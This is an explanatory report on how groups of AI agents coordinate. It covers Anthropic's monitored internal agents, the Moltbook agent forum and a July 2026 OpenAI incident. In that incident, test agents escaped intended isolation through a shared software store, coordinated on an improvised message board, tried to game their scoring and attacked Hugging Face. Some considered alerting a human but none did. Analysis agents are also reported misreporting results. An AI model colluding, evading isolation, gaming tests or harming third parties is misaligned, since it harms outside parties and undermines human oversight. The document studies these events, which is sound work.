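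These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR's researchers checked samples but had to trust much of the rest. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers could rewrite any agent's instructions or stop it at any time, but they could correct only the mistakes they found. They still thought the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the agents.

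Anthropic runs a much larger population of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. It also said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured, which would mean finding a problem, developing and testing a solution, and putting it into use without human involvement.

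Software does most of the supervision of individual actions. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and that about 50 of those reach a person. In ordinary coding work at Anthropic, people's capacity to review code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

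All these figures come from Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI. Outsiders may eventually be able to check more of this. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own employees.

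The 30,000 agents have one developer, which can direct, rewrite or stop any of them. But their number alone does not show how unified they are. They could be 30,000 assistants that each help one engineer and never exchange messages, or a few hundred large teams that each share a plan and a set of files.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-like discussion forum for AI agents. Evans and colleagues call it an "embryonic" glimpse of a future in which billions of human and artificial minds interact. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes its members as personal assistants and coding agents that take part alongside their main work, as programmers do on question-and-answer sites. At one point, according to its homepage, the forum had more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Even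 if no agent had posted more than once, close to half of the registered agents would never have written a post.

The agents that did take part seem to have influenced one another in some ways. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month. After an agent received many upvotes on a post, it tended to post more, and its later posts moved away from the character it had declared for itself. Agents picked up the customs of the communities they posted in and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies, although agents usually stopped replying before a quarrel could grow.

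*Form Without Function* (2026) describes much weaker social ties. Agents seldom returned one another's attention and hardly ever argued, and votes were barely informative about the posts that received them. The two accounts could both be true. Conflict could spread within the few threads that contain it even if most threads contain none, and an agent could respond to upvotes even if other agents gave them almost automatically. But agents may also post more after a popular post for reasons unrelated to the votes, such as new instructions from their owners.

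Any influence came from a small number of posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in comparable human systems.

*Form Without Function* found that the agents also described themselves in similar ways, used similar vocabulary and shared a flattering tone. The study compared their behaviour before and after changes to the platform's instructions. Enforced limits changed the agents' behaviour overnight, but they largely ignored gentler guidance. The amount of posting, commenting, spam and upvoting shifted with the instructions, while the similarities remained, so the study attributes them to the underlying models. Owners' instructions could also have contributed if many owners kept the same default settings throughout.

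People steered the agents by choosing their models, writing their instructions and setting the platform's rules. It is harder to tell how often people wrote the posts themselves. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an agent, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cautions that early reports suggested weak or absent checks on whether a person or an agent was operating an account. A post about machines forming their own society may therefore have come from an agent, with or without a request from its owner, or from a person pretending to be an agent.

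The agents on Moltbook resembled one another much more than they coordinated. They had separate owners and tasks, and little reason to help each other. Most of what they had in common was public text and, probably, closely related models.

### A group that formed without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all got software from the same internal store, and some found that they could leave messages there. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

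About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had its own context, so the board served as their common memory, and it outlasted the agents that wrote on it. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more of its budget left. The newcomer called the founder its predecessor but chose a name to distinguish itself. Another agent lost part of its memory when the system it was running on reset, and later found messages on the board that it did not remember writing.

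Agents often understood messages that looked far too brief to make sense on their own. METR suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, shared weights reduced the effort of passing information between separate contexts, which Liu identified as a handicap for groups of agents.

Shared weights also made it hard to tell whether one agent had copied another or had come up with the same idea independently. On July 9, one agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent set up its own, apparently without having seen the first, and within a day the practice had spread. An observer who saw only the board might have concluded that the second agent copied the first. METR could trace the idea because it had the agents' written reasoning, which researchers who study Moltbook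 generally lack.

The group could correct some of its mistakes. When one agent blamed the resets on a shortage of memory, others reported resets that had happened when plenty of memory was free, and the group dropped the theory. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. A more important mistake, which the group did not correct, was their belief that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained properly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days on an obstacle that did not exist. They had little chance of finding this out, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and could not tell the others whether it had passed.

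### Leaders without much power

The agents took on roles within a day. The founder's successor became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of whom passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with the coordinator. It appointed recruiters to find agents with little time left and persuade them to run risky experiments. But it never controlled most of the work. It sent close to 20% of all assignments on July 9 and only about 5% by July 11, when other agents were coordinating the attack.

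These leaders could not rewrite or stop other agents, so they depended on the others' willingness to cooperate. Most agents seem to have joined the attack without waiting for orders. METR had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason. By the system's count, 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

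The agents also developed rules for work that affected several of them. An agent could claim ownership of a file, tell others to hold off from changing it, or veto a proposal. In one team, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another member looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked that member and left the replacement unchanged. The rules worked less well when one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent.

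The agents also couldn't be sure who was giving the orders, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began attaching cryptographic signatures to their messages. Nineteen agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13, although at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

In the early hours of July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because of an outside process. They included all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply, but so many ordinary members had also stopped that it is unclear whether the group could have functioned without its coordinators.

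### How far the agents shared goals

Each agent had its own task to pass, yet many took risks for the others. Some tried experiments likely to end their own runs so that the rest could learn from the results. One coordinator approved such an experiment on condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". This resembles Shulman's clan, whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group.

But many volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they were giving up little. One with a very large budget left hesitated, then decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that still hoped to pass had invented one of the group's riskier experiments, but it removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer because the danger to its score was too great. These agents seem to have cared about each other's success, but less than about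 their own.

METR saw very little explicit trading of favours and no sign of agents pursuing only their own tasks and leaving the shared work to others. Training may explain some of this. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings, and they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. The incident therefore can't show whether instances of one model would cooperate as readily without that training.

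### Why many agents took no part

Most of the agents in the experiments never used the board. Those that did had usually received an impossible task and were looking for a way round it, which agents with achievable tasks had less reason to do.

About 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board did not join the attack, most of them probably because of timing. The board opened on July 8 and the attack began in earnest on July 11, by which time many of the early users had finished. METR counted 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it started. Over 90% of them joined, so this group included at most about 50 of the 500 non-participants.

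Very few agents are known to have refused to take part in the attack. One recognised it as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept taking part but skipped a step that it thought posed huge ethical risks. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined anyway. A scan of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reported their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

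METR had transcripts from nearly all the agents that used the board, but the transcripts were so long that its understanding of the incident depends heavily on the analysis agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The researchers warn that this analysis may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. This bias is less likely to affect the counts of agents and messages than the descriptions of teamwork.

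### Why some groups organise themselves

The table places the four cases on the main dimensions.

| Case | Weights | Memory | Goals | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR's analysis agents** | Mostly one model | Separate contexts, with reports passed between agents | Assigned by the researchers | Researchers, through orchestrators |
| **Anthropic's internal agents** | Claude models | Separate contexts; extent of sharing unclear | Assigned by staff | Anthropic, with automated monitors |
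| **Moltbook** | Uncertain mix, with similar results | Mostly separate, apart from public posts | Set by each owner | Owners and the platform |
| **OpenAI agents in July 2026** | About 95% one model | Separate contexts and a shared board | Separate tasks, with a common interest in passing | Coordinators by persuasion; OpenAI could stop them |

The July agents were closest to a coalition of near-copies. They were more unified than Moltbook's agents in weights, memory and goals, but they were not a unified agent because they kept separate tasks, sometimes worked against each other by accident, and followed several overlapping plans.

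Both groups consisted of agents that resembled one another and had a place to exchange messages, but only the July agents developed a working division of labour. They shared a problem, and any agent that solved it could help hundreds of others. They also ran for days at a time and had some training in collaboration. Any of these differences might explain the result, but the two cases can't show which one mattered because the differences all occurred together. An experimenter could test the effect of a shared problem by giving several groups of the same model identical message boards and giving only some of the groups a shared problem.

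It is also unclear how often such groups form. OpenAI investigated this one because it attacked another company, and a group that had only shared notes and harmed nobody might never have been noticed. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, and there have been reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. To estimate how common this is, investigators would also need records of groups that had the same opportunity and did not take it. The July transcripts do not provide these records, because OpenAI selected them by searching for agents that had interacted with the board or shown signs of the intrusion.
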